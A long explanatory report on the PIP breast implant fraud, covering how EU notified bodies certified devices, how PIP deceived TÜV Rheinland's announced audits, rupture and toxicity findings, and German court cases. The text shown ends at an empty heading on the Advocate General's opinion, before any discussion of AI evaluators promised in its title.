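# The PIP breast implant scandal: how a notified body's oversight failed, how EU rules changed, and what follows for AI evaluators

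## How notified bodies certified medical devices before 2013

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French manufacturer of breast implants. In March 2010 inspectors from Afssaps, the French agency for the safety of health products, found that the company had been filling implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. *Medical devices* (2012), a European Commission press release, estimates that PIP had sold about 400,000 silicone implants worldwide, and that around 40,000 women in the United Kingdom and 30,000 in France had them.

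The implants carried the CE marking, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU requirements. PIP could use the marking because TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved PIP's quality management system, the documented procedures for designing, making and checking its products. European law did not require a government agency to approve the implants before sale.

The Council of the European Communities chose that arrangement deliberately in the governing law, *Council Directive 93/42/EEC of 14 June 1993 concerning medical devices* (1993), usually called the Medical Devices Directive. Before the directive, each member state had its own safety rules and inspection procedures for devices, and the differences hindered trade. The Council followed the "new approach", a model from a 1985 resolution. Under this model, legislators set only general "essential requirements",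 for instance that a device used as intended must not compromise the patient's safety. Private standards bodies work out the technical detail, and a manufacturer whose product meets the requirements may sell it in every member state.

After the scandal, the French Senate set up an inquiry, which published its findings in *Rapport d'information* (Cazeau, 2012). The report quotes the Commission's 2000 guide, which explains that under this model public authorities should confine themselves to essentials and leave companies the widest latitude in meeting their obligations to the public. In the United States, by contrast, a single public agency, the Food and Drug Administration, regulates the whole device sector.

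### Who appointed, chose and paid the certifier

Europe relied on notified bodies to check high-risk devices. A notified body is a private or public organisation that a member state has designated to assess whether products meet the legal requirements before manufacturers may sell them. This procedure is called conformity assessment.

Each member state approved and monitored its notified bodies through a national designating authority. The authority assessed candidates against a short list of criteria in Annex XI of the Directive. The body and its staff could not design, make, supply or use the devices they inspected. They needed suitable training, facilities and experience, and the body had to carry liability insurance unless the state assumed the liability. The member state then notified the Commission, which gave the body an identification number and published its name. If a body stopped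 meeting the criteria, the state had to withdraw the notification. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le difficile équilibre entre sécurité et innovation* put the number of notified bodies in Europe at about 80.

Each state largely decided how strictly to check its notified bodies. Cazeau found no common European procedure for monitoring them. The Commission's guidelines were more detailed than the Directive but not binding. France had only one notified body for implantable devices, and it was public, while Germany had four and Italy five. Most notified bodies were private, for-profit companies.

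Under Article 11, a manufacturer could apply to "a body of his choice" anywhere in Europe, provided that the body's designation covered the task, so a French company could hire a German body. The manufacturer signed a contract with the body and paid it. In a written question, a member of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, criticised this arrangement and the practice of announcing inspection days in advance.

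The Council of the European Communities anticipated this danger and put two safeguards into Annex XI. Staff had to be free from "all pressures and inducements, particularly financial", and a body's pay could not depend on the number or results of its inspections. These rules prohibited success fees but did little about the pressure from a client who could take its business elsewhere. Cazeau warned that manufacturers might look for the cheapest and quickest certifier, or one with a reputation for being undemanding, and some witnesses suggested a uniform tariff so that price would not affect the choice. The inquiry's summary in *Santé, beauté, une priorité* (Jouanno and Cazeau, 2012) used the term "forum shopping" for manufacturers who try a less exacting body after a first refusal. Applicants had to declare in writing that they had not applied to another body for the same quality system, and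 notified bodies had to share information about refusals with one another on request. But the inquiry found no sanction for a manufacturer that did not disclose a refusal.

PIP probably did not seek out a lax certifier. TÜV Rheinland had an excellent reputation with regulators and manufacturers, as Cazeau acknowledged, and was one of only eight notified bodies that Canada had recognised for its own market. Fees can also have the subtler effect of making an auditor slow to suspect a long-standing client, though this is hard to demonstrate in any single case.

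The patient had no part in the contract and could see little of what the certifier had done. Cazeau cites a 2011 study in the *British Medical Journal* in which researchers asked notified bodies for the clinical data behind high-risk devices. The bodies refused, saying that they worked for the manufacturer and regarded the data as commercially sensitive.

Public authorities were not much better informed. *État des lieux des contrôles opérés par les autorités sanitaires* (Direction générale de la santé and Afssaps, 2012) describes what notified bodies reported to them. A notified body told the authority that had designated it which certificates it had issued, changed, suspended, withdrawn or refused. It sent its audit reports to the manufacturer, and the authority received the assessment files only if it asked. PIP's factory was in France but its notified body was German, so news of its certificates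 went to Germany, while Afssaps was responsible for the French market. Afssaps could inspect a manufacturer, demand its documents or test devices in a laboratory, but it generally did so after the devices were on sale and in response to signs of a problem.

Manufacturers and doctors reported injuries and malfunctions to the national authorities. TÜV Rheinland's representative told the senators that notified bodies did not receive figures on implant ruptures. Maria Donawa and Roger Gray, two device regulation consultants, wrote in GMP Review (2012) that auditors routinely checked a manufacturer's own incident records during their visits. Notified bodies therefore learned of incidents mainly from the companies they audited.

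### The risk classes

How much checking a device needed depended on which of the Directive's four classes it was in. The classes rose with the vulnerability of the body and the risks of the device's design and manufacture. The examples below come from Cazeau's report, and the descriptions of the checks come from the Directive's preamble.

| Class | Examples | Check before sale |
|---|---|---|
| I | Wheelchairs, spectacles, tongue depressors | As a rule, the manufacturer alone |
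| IIa | Contact lenses, hearing aids | A notified body checks the production stage |
| IIb | Condoms, infusion pumps, dialysis machines | A notified body inspects design and manufacture |
| III | Devices touching the heart; hip, knee and shoulder joints; breast implants | A notified body must explicitly authorise the device beforehand |

The general rule originally put long-term implants in class IIb, with exceptions for those that touch the heart or central nervous system, are absorbed by the body, change chemically inside it, or have a biological effect. Silicone breast implants normally met none of these exceptions, so they were in class IIb. The European Commission's *Commission Directive 2003/12/EC* (2003) moved all breast implants up to class III as an exception to the general rule, at the request of France and the United Kingdom. The change applied from 1 September 2003, and implants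 already on the market had to be reassessed before 1 March 2004.

The Commission's stated reason for moving breast implants from class IIb to class III was that notified bodies would have to examine their design dossiers, the files describing a high-risk device's design and materials. Under the most common certification route, manufacturers had to submit these dossiers only for class III devices. From 2004, TÜV Rheinland therefore had to read more of PIP's paperwork, but the reclassification did not require anyone to cut open an implant.

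### Full quality assurance, step by step

A class III manufacturer could choose between several procedures. PIP chose "full quality assurance", set out in Annex II, and so did the vast majority of manufacturers, according to Donawa and Gray. The notified body had no say in whether the chosen procedure suited the product.

The manufacturer first applied to the notified body with the documents of its quality management system. These had to cover the company's organisation and quality objectives, its methods for controlling design, its manufacturing procedures, and the tests it would run before, during and after production. They also had to cover purchasing, so PIP's buying of silicone was formally part of the system that TÜV Rheinland was certifying.

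The notified body then audited the system. At least one member of the audit team needed experience assessing the technology concerned. The team had to inspect the manufacturer's premises, but could inspect suppliers' premises only "in duly substantiated cases". The notified body had to presume that the system met the legal requirements if the manufacturer followed the relevant harmonised standard, a technical standard that the EU recognises for this purpose.

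Separately, the notified body examined the design dossier, which described the implant's design, manufacture and performance. It could ask for further tests or proof, and if satisfied, it issued a design-examination certificate identifying the approved design. With certificates for both the system and the design, PIP could sign its declaration of conformity and put the CE marking on its implants, next to TÜV Rheinland's identification number. The notified body's decisions were valid for up to five years, after which the manufacturer could apply for an extension.

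Between renewals, notified bodies carried out surveillance audits to check that the manufacturer still followed its approved quality management system. The Directive required these audits "periodically" without fixing an interval. French authorities said yearly audits were usual, and TÜV Rheinland told the Senate inquiry that it audited manufacturers at least once a year. According to the EU Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, slightly less than once a year, and always by appointment.

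Finally, the manufacturer had to tell the notified body about any planned substantial changes to its quality system and get further approval for any change to the approved design that could affect conformity. The French authorities took this to include a change of raw materials. On that reading, PIP had to declare the industrial gel before using it. But the rule relied on manufacturers to report their own changes, and a manufacturer that was secretly switching materials had a strong reason not to report it.

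### Certifying a system and testing a product

TÜV Rheinland certified under Annex II that PIP had procedures which, if followed, would produce implants that met the requirements. PIP carried out the quality checks on the implants itself, and TÜV Rheinland reviewed the results. Such a certificate supports a conclusion about a particular implant only if the records match what happens in the factory.

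This approach has considerable advantages. Many manufacturing faults come from poor procedures, and an auditor who corrects a procedure improves every later product. Some tests also destroy the item tested, so they can't be used on every product. But the approach largely assumes that the manufacturer is acting in good faith.

The Directive also contained procedures in which the notified body examined the product itself. In "type-examination", under Annex III, the manufacturer submitted a specimen, and the body checked that it matched its documentation and carried out or arranged the necessary tests. A class III manufacturer that chose type-examination also had to use a second procedure that covered production. One option was "verification" under Annex IV, in which the notified body tested either every product or a random sample from each batch. The sampling plan had to ensure that a batch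 with a set share of defective items, between 3 and 7 percent, had only a 5 percent chance of passing. If that share was set at 5 percent and no defects were allowed in the sample, the body had to test about 59 items from a large batch. Testing a single implant would have been enough to catch a batch in which every implant contained the wrong gel, provided that the tests covered the gel's composition.

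Jouanno and Cazeau are only partly right that certification went wrong when PIP chose a review of its documentation over the examination of a sample. After a sample passed this type-examination, a class III manufacturer could still avoid batch testing by choosing "production quality assurance" under Annex V, which, like the documentation route, relied on audits of a quality system. A dishonest company could have submitted one implant with the proper gel and then filled the rest with something cheaper. Of the procedures open to PIP, only verification under Annex IV guaranteed that someone other than the manufacturer would keep testing finished implants, and the manufacturer was free to avoid it.

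### Visits without notice

Annex II let notified bodies check more than paperwork. It required them to "periodically carry out appropriate inspections and assessments" as part of ordinary surveillance. Unannounced visits were optional. The notified body "may pay unannounced visits to the manufacturer", and during a visit it "may, where necessary, carry out or ask for tests", but only to check that the quality system was working properly.

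Annex VI of the same Directive, a procedure based on the manufacturer's final inspection and testing, set a firmer rule. Unannounced visits were still optional, but a notified body that made one had to take a sample of finished products on site, have it tested, and act if any item failed. Manufacturers could use this procedure for devices in classes IIa and IIb but not in class III, the highest-risk class, so the duty to take samples on an unannounced visit did not apply to class III devices.

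The manufacturer had to allow the notified body to carry out all necessary inspections and give it all relevant information, and the body could demand further data where it had good reason. Certifiers interpreted these powers as meant for unusual cases. Representatives of the German notified bodies told the Senate inquiry that, on the documentation route, they could work only from the file they received as long as it was in order, and that they could ask for samples only in exceptional cases, when there was some indication of a problem with the product. Courts later had to decide how far the law supported that interpretation.

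In February 2012 the Commission proposed discussing with member states how they could tighten surveillance immediately under existing law. Its list of possible measures included more unannounced inspections and more sample testing. In 2013 the European Union recommended that notified bodies add unannounced audits to their regular ones.

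## How PIP passed announced audits and how it was caught

PIP's design dossier named one filling for its silicone implants, a gel that the supplier Nusil had formulated for implants. An implant maker buys the gel as two liquids and mixes three parts of the first with one part of the second. A platinum catalyst then joins the silicone molecules into a network that holds an unreactive oil in place. PIP bought this gel and used it in some implants, but filled most of them with a cheaper mixture of its own.

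### The approved gel and the substitute

The most detailed account of that mixture is in *Situation update on checking procedures performed by the health authorities* (2012), the English version of the report by the French health directorate (DGS) and Afssaps. After the March 2010 inspection, PIP gave Afssaps two recipes, PIP 1 and PIP 2, and said it had switched from the first to the second in 2008.

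| Ingredient | PIP 1 | PIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unreactive silicone oil | 29 kg | 29 kg |
| Reactive (vinyl) silicone oil | 1.35 kg | 2.68 kg |
| Cross-linking product, part A | 350 g | 140 g |
| Cross-linking product, part B | 65 g | 140 g |

Unreactive oil therefore made up more than 90 percent of the weight. PIP bought its oils from distributors of industrial chemicals, and the manufacturers, Momentive and Bluestar, did not intend them for medical use.

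The cross-linking product, which was supposed to bind the mixture into a gel, is sold mainly for protecting electronic components. Its manufacturer recommends ten parts of A to one part of B. PIP used about five to one in the first recipe and equal amounts in the second. Laboratories later found little or no cross-linking in the mixture, which was thick only because of the vinyl oil.

PIP had no written procedure for making these gels. A week after the inspection ended, an employee emailed Afssaps to explain how he used to make them. Batches differed so much that the laboratories could not match a gel's properties to its period of manufacture, and one gel labelled PIP 1 had the chemical profile of PIP 2.

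PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told the inspectors that he had always used his own gel in the smooth and textured models. Afssaps used company data to compile a production history, which lists PIP 1 in both models from 2001, when France let PIP's silicone implants back on the market. MHRA, the British device regulator, also gave 2001 as the starting year, but the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) dates the use of unauthorised gel to 2002–2010. The first months are uncertain because Afssaps inspected the factory in June 2001 and saw only Nusil gel there.

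PIP made two further changes that matter for the audits. From April 2006, according to PIP, it used the approved gel in its microtextured and asymmetrical models, so it was making compliant and fraudulent implants at the same time. From mid-2007 it left out the barrier layer, a coating in the shell that slows silicone from seeping out.

### Thirteen audits and no fraud found

PIP's staff knew when the auditors were coming. Lincoln Daily News' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* reports that a police investigation found they removed evidence of the cheaper gel before TÜV Rheinland's annual inspections. A former employee said the company also kept two databases to outwit the certifier, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. Staff recorded the approved gel in the batch files, the manufacturing records for each lot, regardless of what the implants contained.

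An auditor who compared the design dossier with the batch files would therefore have found that they agreed. PIP did buy some Nusil gel, so it presumably also had genuine containers and invoices to show.

DGS/Afssaps list every visit that TÜV Rheinland made:

| Date | Days | Type of audit | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–23 October 1996 | 2 | Pre-certification | None given |
| 15–16 July 1997 | 2 | Certification | Favourable; certificate in October 1997 |
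| 19 October 1998 | 1 | Surveillance | Compliant |
| 18–19 January 2000 | 2 | Surveillance | Compliant |
| 21–22 November 2000 | 2 | Surveillance | Compliant |
| 6 December 2001 | 1 | Surveillance | Compliant |
| 16–18 July 2002 | 3 | Renewal | Favourable; certificate in October 2002 |
| 24–25 November 2003 | 2 | Surveillance | Compliant |
| 24–26 November 2004 | 3 | Surveillance | Compliant |
| 27–29 March 2006 | 3 | Surveillance | Compliant |
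| 4–7 September 2007 | 4 | Renewal | Compliant; certificate in December 2007 |
| 18–20 February 2009 | 3 | Surveillance | Compliant |
| 25–27 January 2010 | 3 | Surveillance | Compliant |

Le Quotidien du Médecin also counted 13 checks, but dated them all from October 1997 onwards, which does not match the list here. The EU Court of Justice gave a figure of eight visits between 1998 and 2008, one fewer than the nine listed.

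Eight of the 13 audits took place after PIP's silicone implants returned to the French market in April 2001, and those eight totalled 22 days on site. TÜV Rheinland did not visit in 2005 or 2008. PIP changed its recipe in June 2008, in the middle of a 17-month gap between audits.

TÜV Rheinland reviewed the design dossier separately. According to a French ruling available from the Court of Justice of the European Union, PIP submitted the design on 25 February 2004 and had its certificate 19 days later, on 15 March. Some of the work may have been done earlier, since DGS and Afssaps connect the review with an additional audit around the November 2003 visit. The certificate came two weeks after the deadline for reassessing implants already on sale. TÜV Rheinland issued a second design certificate in May 2009. Both times, its reviewers assessed a design based on Nusil gel. In 2004 PIP was apparently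 not using that gel in any of the silicone implants it sold, and in 2009 it was using it in only some models.

The most direct check the auditors could have asked for was a laboratory test of a finished implant. When Afssaps tested seized implants in 2010, it needed only a method that separates molecules by size to tell both PIP recipes from the Nusil gel. The auditors could also have compared PIP's purchases of Nusil gel with its output, a check the French courts later focused on. Finally, they could have read PIP's quarterly complaint reports. PIP told Afssaps of 84 ruptures in 2007 alone, so much of the evidence of a problem was in its own files.

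The auditors had no way of knowing about a second database that nobody showed them, or about containers that staff had taken away. After a 2018 court ruling, TÜV Rheinland went further and said that the fraud "was not detectable". That is plausible for an auditor who saw only the paperwork and a tidied factory, but anyone who opened an implant and sent the gel to a laboratory could have detected it.

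Laboratory tests could still miss the fraud, however, if PIP chose the samples. In June 2001 Afssaps asked PIP to send it five silicone implants for analysis, and the company could probably choose which ones to send. The agency's laboratory summarised the results in April 2003, and they indicated that the implants contained only Nusil gel. In later inspections Afssaps's inspectors picked the samples themselves and put them under seal.

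### Warnings that did not reach the certifier

The first warnings about PIP came before its certification. In August 1996 the French health ministry's hospitals directorate received anonymous letters and faxes alleging that PIP had failed to report incidents and batch recalls. Inspectors from the regional pharmacy inspectorate and the national anti-fraud office visited the factory three times that autumn. They found that PIP often just logged and stored returned implants without analysing what had gone wrong, that it tested few finished implants, and that it had reported no incidents to the authorities. Their report went to the ministry and the public prosecutor in Toulon.

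TÜV Rheinland made its pre-certification visit 11 days after the last of these inspections. The ministry wrote to TÜV Rheinland in January 1997, but DGS/Afssaps describe the letter only as a request to confirm that PIP's saline implants were going through the CE marking procedure. They don't mention the ministry passing on the inspectors' findings.

In May 2000 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected PIP, which was then selling saline implants in the United States. Clinica's *Scandal-ridden PIP implant firm had been on FDA's radar since 2000* (2011) reported that the inspection found problems with manufacturing and quality control. In June the FDA sent PIP a letter warning that the company had failed to follow good manufacturing practice. The French authorities did not know about the letter at the time. When PIP described its position on the American market to Afssaps in September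 2001, it left out both the inspection and the warning. TÜV Rheinland audited the factory five months after the letter and found the quality system compliant. Nothing in the French record suggests that TÜV Rheinland had seen the letter.

In December 2000 Afssaps suspended PIP's silicone implants because the company had not supplied enough data on seepage and on how the body tolerates the gel. It lifted the suspension in April 2001 and inspected the factory on 5 and 6 June. The inspectors found several major faults, including inadequate quality assurance for raw materials. In one batch PIP had mixed the two parts of the Nusil gel in a ratio of 2.7 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. PIP withdrew the batch and suggested that a weighing error was the cause. In December 2001 Afssaps declared all the faults resolved and wrote that it would verify the corrections at its next inspection. That inspection took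 place more than eight years later.

A dispute that summer showed how much the regulator, Afssaps, relied on the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. PIP was washing its implants in a disinfectant whose manufacturer did not recommend it for this use, and on 13 August 2001 Afssaps demanded that PIP stop selling them. PIP refused to organise a recall and sent Afssaps a summary of a TÜV Rheinland audit that showed no particular risk. On 23 August Afssaps dropped its plan to suspend the implants, noting that the process matched the CE marking file and that TÜV Rheinland had validated the process. PIP explained over the following weeks that TÜV Rheinland had known about the disinfectant since 1997 and had not assessed it as a potential risk.

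The day before Afssaps dropped the plan, the Australian regulator wrote to complain about PIP's poor answers to its questions. It suspected a fault in the company's quality assurance. Afssaps replied the same day with the conclusions of its June inspection.

Afssaps then left oversight of the factory to the notified body, TÜV Rheinland. Afssaps had between five and nine medical device inspectors in those years to cover several thousand manufacturers and distributors. The two organisations shared little information, and Afssaps's inspection unit received no report of problems from TÜV Rheinland between 2001 and 2009.

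In May 2006, 28 claimants in Nottingham sued PIP under the British Consumer Protection Act, saying that the shells were too weak and that leaks could cause pain and inflammation. Another claimant went to the High Court in London that year. Neither the French authorities nor the British regulator knew about these cases at the time, and the French account does not mention TÜV Rheinland having heard of them.

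### How Afssaps read the rupture reports

Surgeons and manufacturers both reported ruptures to Afssaps, and for PIP's silicone implants the two sets of figures diverged sharply:

| Year | Ruptures reported by surgeons | Ruptures reported by PIP |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 4 | 12 |
| 2006 | 4 | 24 |
| 2007 | 5 | 84 |
| 2008 | 21 | 120 |
| 2009 | 29 | 124 |

Some breast implants of every brand rupture, so Afssaps did not investigate each case. It divided each brand's ruptures by the number of implants sold and looked for unusual changes. It compared brands using only surgeons' reports, because most of PIP's competitors submitted none themselves.

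PIP's reported rupture rate did not stand out. By the end of 2009, surgeons had reported ruptures in 0.11 percent of its implants, compared with 0.12 percent for Sebbin and 0.07 percent for Allergan. Afssaps attributed the steep rise in PIP's own reports to over-reporting.

This was reasonable in one respect, because a company that reports every rupture will always look worse than one that reports none. But the agency could have compared PIP's own rates over time. With the company's reports included, the cumulative rate rose from 0.12 percent in 2006 to 0.61 percent in 2009, and a change in the company's willingness to report is not an obvious explanation for that rise. The surgeons' figures were also too low. Afssaps later learned of another 85 ruptures that had happened by the end of 2009, which would have doubled the surgeons' count.

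Some surgeons were more insistent. One in Marseille reported in July 2008 that an implant had ruptured after eight months, and asked PIP to recall the batch. By October he had decided to stop using PIP's implants. He emailed Afssaps in November 2008 and got no answer, then sent a registered letter in October 2009. He filed 13 incident reports in 2008 and 2009. Afssaps replied on 3 March 2010.

The warnings became specific in late 2009. On 26 November a member of the national committee on device incidents forwarded a tip-off to Afssaps, with photographs of raw-material containers that did not come from Nusil. One label bore PIP's name and the town of its factory. On 10 December the agency's director-general told his device department that a Paris breast surgeon and several colleagues had seen unusually early ruptures.

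Afssaps summoned PIP on 18 December and asked about its raw materials, its manufacturing process and its incidents since 2004. PIP answered that ruptures had risen because sales had. But its sales of silicone implants in France had fallen from about 13,000 in 2004 to about 5,600 in 2009. In January, PIP sent documents on its suppliers in which the only gel listed was Nusil's.

TÜV Rheinland carried out its last audit during this exchange, from 25 to 27 January 2010, and again found the quality system compliant. Afssaps had received the photographs two months earlier, but the French chronology contains no message from the agency to TÜV Rheinland about the photographs or the ruptures before the March inspection.

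Sources disagree about how early Afssaps should have acted. DGS/Afssaps concluded that the agency had received too few incident reports before 2009 to show that PIP's implants were riskier than others, but this holds only if PIP's own reports are left out. According to an internal document reported on by Mediapart, an earlier withdrawal would have prevented between 6,000 and 10,000 French women from receiving the implants.

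### The inspection of March 2010

Afssaps inspected PIP because it already had concerns, although the five days' notice it gave made the inspection look routine. According to DGS/Afssaps, the agency's device department decided on an inspection in February, after finding that some of PIP's documents did not match. On 1 March it asked the inspection unit to visit as soon as possible because of the number of ruptures. The French government later also cited an unexplained drift in PIP's rupture rates in its answer to the Assemblée nationale.

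*The great French breast implant scandal* (Sage, Huet and Rosnoblet, 2012) says that the inspectors were acting on a tip. This is partly right, since the tip-off had helped to persuade Afssaps that something was wrong, but the inspection unit did not yet suspect fraud. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported the testimony of Jean-Christophe Born, a chemical engineer who made the visit with his colleague Thierry Sirdey. Born said they had warned the company because the purpose of their visit was to understand the cause of the ruptures. On 15 March, the day before they arrived, the inspector in charge received a photograph of containers of an undeclared silicone oil.

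The inspectors spent the first day reviewing the design dossier without problems. On the second day, 17 March, they discovered the fraud. According to Sage and colleagues, six discarded plastic containers of Silopren, an industrial liquid silicone, were lined up along an outside wall of the production site. Mas admitted the next day that he had been using his own gel. The inspectors stayed a day longer than planned and impounded all the implants on the site so that PIP could not sell them.

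Afssaps informed the public prosecutor on 17 March, and a search of the premises followed a week later. TÜV Rheinland suspended the design certificate on 26 March. On 29 March Afssaps suspended the sale, export and use of the implants, and on 6 April TÜV Rheinland withdrew all of PIP's certificates. Mas's conviction for deceiving the certifier, among other offences, became final in 2018.

DGS and Afssaps doubted that an unannounced inspection would have uncovered such a well-organised fraud. Afssaps had an interest in that view, because after 2001 it did not visit the factory again until the inspection that exposed the fraud. That inspection was announced, as TÜV Rheinland's always were, so surprise was not essential. But the Afssaps inspectors knew that the implants were failing and had a picture of what to look for. They had also come to find the cause of a defect in the product, whereas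 TÜV Rheinland's auditors came to check a quality system.

### Ruptures

After the suspension, surgeons reported far more ruptures. PIP's cumulative rate of reported ruptures rose from 0.11 percent at the end of 2009 to 0.42 percent a year later, while the next highest brand, Sebbin, was at 0.14 percent. By the end of 2011 PIP's rate was 0.94 percent. These figures exaggerate the difference between the brands, because the publicity led surgeons to report PIP ruptures they would not otherwise have reported. They also understate how many implants had failed, since many ruptures cause no symptoms and nobody had examined most of the women.

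Afssaps therefore surveyed 11 surgeons directly in May and June 2010. Together they had used 10,924 PIP implants and knew of 130 ruptures, or 1.2 percent. Individual surgeons' rates ranged from zero to 10 percent. In a second survey, six surgeons reported on 998 women they had re-examined, and their rates ranged from 0.4 to 11 percent. Differences in follow-up may explain some of this spread, and so may differences between the implants, since the gel varied so much.

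The highest overall rupture rate came from a medical thesis at Rouen University Hospital. It covered 99 women with 192 PIP implants who had surgery there between 2005 and 2010. Of those implants, 23 (12 percent) had ruptured, 16 of them within two years of implantation. But the group was small and came from a single hospital.

The most informative figures come from women who had their implants removed as a precaution. *Les prothèses mammaires implantables PIP* (2013), a report by ANSM, the agency that succeeded Afssaps, covers 10,900 French women who did so between the suspension and the end of 2012. None had shown clinical or ultrasound signs of a problem, but surgeons found a ruptured, seeping or otherwise defective implant in 1,603 of them, about 15 percent. In 79 percent, they found neither a defect nor any harm to the patient.

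Another 4,061 women had their implants removed after a problem was found. The ruptures that doctors detected before removal had happened after 6.3 years on average, while breast implants usually last more than ten years. None of these studies followed both PIP's implants and another brand's in comparable patients, so they support the conclusion that PIP's ruptured earlier and more often but do not reliably show by how much.

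The shell may be part of the cause. In tests by the French national testing laboratory, the textured implants failed the standard for how far a shell must stretch before it breaks, and the smooth ones only just passed. Both types met the standard for resistance to fatigue. Implants made after 2007 released more silicone, probably because PIP had stopped including the barrier layer.

### Toxicity, cancer and the advice on removal

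In one of their three main tests of the gel, Afssaps and outside laboratories exposed mouse cells to it, and the cells survived. In another, they injected gel from four implants under the skin of five rabbits. All four gels caused redness and swelling that had not gone away after 15 days. Three were mildly irritant and one moderately so, and none complied with the international standard. These results fit the inflammation that doctors saw in some patients. In earlier tests for its manufacturer, the Nusil gel had not irritated rabbits' muscle tissue any more than a plastic control strip did.

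The third set of tests looked for damage to genes and chromosomes, which can lead to cancer. Tests on bacteria and on human blood cells were negative. A test on mice in 2010 showed no statistically significant effect, but some animals had unusually high values, so Afssaps ordered a second series with heavier exposure. Four of the six batches in that series, including one of Nusil gel, were negative, and the other two gave unclear results.

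Each batch seemed to be unique, so DGS/Afssaps concluded that negative results for most batches could not go far towards settling the matter, as they would have with a normal product. The British regulator's tests in 2010 also found no genetic damage, and its chemical analyses indicated no toxicological problem.

Concern about cancer grew in November 2011, when Afssaps learned that a woman who had received PIP implants had died of anaplastic large-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer of the immune system. The FDA had already tentatively linked this cancer to breast implants in general. France's national cancer institute reviewed the evidence in December and found that women with PIP implants had no higher risk of this lymphoma than women with other brands, and no higher risk of ordinary breast cancer than other women.

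By the end of 2012, doctors had reported 64 cases of breast cancer among women with PIP implants, and no further case of the lymphoma. The count alone is weak evidence that the implants caused cancer, because breast cancer is common and some of the women had already had it before they received their implants. According to ANSM, the European Commission's scientific experts agreed with the French institute that the tumours were not connected to the particular characteristics of PIP's implants.

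In September 2010 an Afssaps committee decided that the available data did not justify recommending preventive removal for all women with PIP implants, because another operation carries its own risks. In December 2011 the cancer institute's experts also saw no grounds for urgent removal. On 23 December the French health minister nonetheless asked surgeons to offer removal to every woman with the implants, including those without symptoms, and health insurance paid for it.

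DGS and Afssaps defended the offer as a precaution. They considered it justified, whatever the cancer data showed, because the gel was illegal, poor in quality, variable and irritant. By early 2012 only Germany and the Czech Republic had joined France in recommending preventive removal, and many other member states were waiting for the opinion of the Commission's scientific committee.

### How many implants and how many women

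The published totals are inconsistent. The Commission estimated about 400,000 implants worldwide, while Le Quotidien du Médecin put sales between 2001 and 2010 at nearly a million. Lincoln Daily News gave the number of women as 300,000, and Aesthetic Medicine's *French appeals court upholds sentence for PIP boss* (2016) gave it as at least 125,000.

Some of the confusion comes from mixing up the number of implants with the number of women. Most cosmetic patients receive two implants, and women having a reconstruction often receive one. At two each, the Commission's estimate of 400,000 implants would mean about 200,000 women, and the newspaper's estimate of a million would mean about 500,000. The figure of 300,000 women falls between these and matches neither.

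The national figures are more reliable. Afssaps counted 73,251 PIP silicone implants sold in France up to the end of 2009, and ANSM estimated that 30,000 women there had them when sales stopped. That is more than two per woman, partly because some women had already had theirs removed or replaced. PIP sold 84,312 implants in the United Kingdom, which agrees well with Mediapart's figure of more than 42,000 women. Mediapart also counted 25,000 women in Brazil.

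These three countries alone account for about 97,000 women, and PIP sold its implants in 71 countries, so 125,000 is best read as a minimum. The available figures are not enough to determine where the worldwide total lies between that and half a million. Not all of these women received the substitute gel, since PIP filled some models with Nusil. Some may not have known that their implants came from PIP, because the Dutch company Rofil sold them under its own name.

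## What EU law required of the notified body, and how German courts applied it

On 1 December 2008, Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants at a private clinic in Germany. She had them removed in 2012 on medical advice. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000 for pain and suffering and sought a declaration that it was liable for any future financial losses. According to the Court of Justice's later summary of her case, she argued that TÜV Rheinland had not inspected PIP's delivery notes and invoices, which would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone.

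PIP's bankruptcy led other women to look for other defendants. The legal scholars Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, mention claims against PIP's insurer Allianz, surgeons, clinics and public health agencies.

The regional court in Frankenthal dismissed Schmitt's claim in March 2013 on three grounds. It found that she had not shown any damage to her health, since it did not count the risk of a rupture as harm. It also found that she had not shown that her implants contained industrial silicone, although she could have had them tested after their removal. Finally, it held that TÜV Rheinland had not breached any duty, because the Directive did not oblige it to inspect implants or make unannounced visits. The lack of proof about the silicone weakened her case, since PIP filled some of its models with the approved gel.

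In January 2014 the higher regional court in Zweibrücken dismissed Schmitt's appeal on more fundamental grounds. It held that TÜV Rheinland owed her nothing, because certification served to get the manufacturer's products onto the market, not to protect patients. It also found that TÜV Rheinland was not at fault, because regular announced visits were enough unless something suggested improper production. According to *PIP silicone breast implants*, a summary by the law firm Noerr, both courts held that TÜV Rheinland had to inspect PIP's quality system but not the materials.

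### Two routes to compensation

Schmitt had no contract with TÜV Rheinland, but German law offered her two main ways to claim. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, explained the conditions for each in a later ruling on PIP, *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020).

One was a contract with protective effect for third parties, which lets an outsider sue when a company breaches the duties of care in its contract with someone else. The courts ask what the two parties, acting in good faith, would have wanted. They apply strict conditions so that nobody faces liability to an unlimited number of strangers. The outsider must come into contact with the service as intended, and poor work must expose her to the same dangers as the customer. The customer must have a particular interest in protecting her, and the company must have been able to recognise this. She must also need the protection,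 which she may not if she has an equivalent claim against someone else.

The other route was section 823(2) of the German Civil Code, which makes anyone who culpably breaches a "protective statute" liable for the resulting damage. A statute qualifies if the legislature intended it at least partly to protect individuals against the kind of harm in question. A rule made for the general public does not qualify merely because individuals benefit from it. An individual right to damages must also fit sensibly into liability law as a whole.

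Both routes depended on why the law involved a notified body at all. The German statute on medical devices implemented the Medical Devices Directive, so this was a matter of EU law. In the Bundesgerichtshof's *Beschluss vom 9. April 2015* (2015), the judges therefore paused the case and referred three questions to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg:

- Does a notified body for class III devices act to protect all potential patients, and can it therefore be directly and unrestrictedly liable to them if it culpably breaches its duties?
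- Must it examine devices, either in general or at least when there is cause?
- Must it examine the manufacturer's business records or make unannounced inspections, either in general or at least when there is cause?

### The Advocate General's opinion

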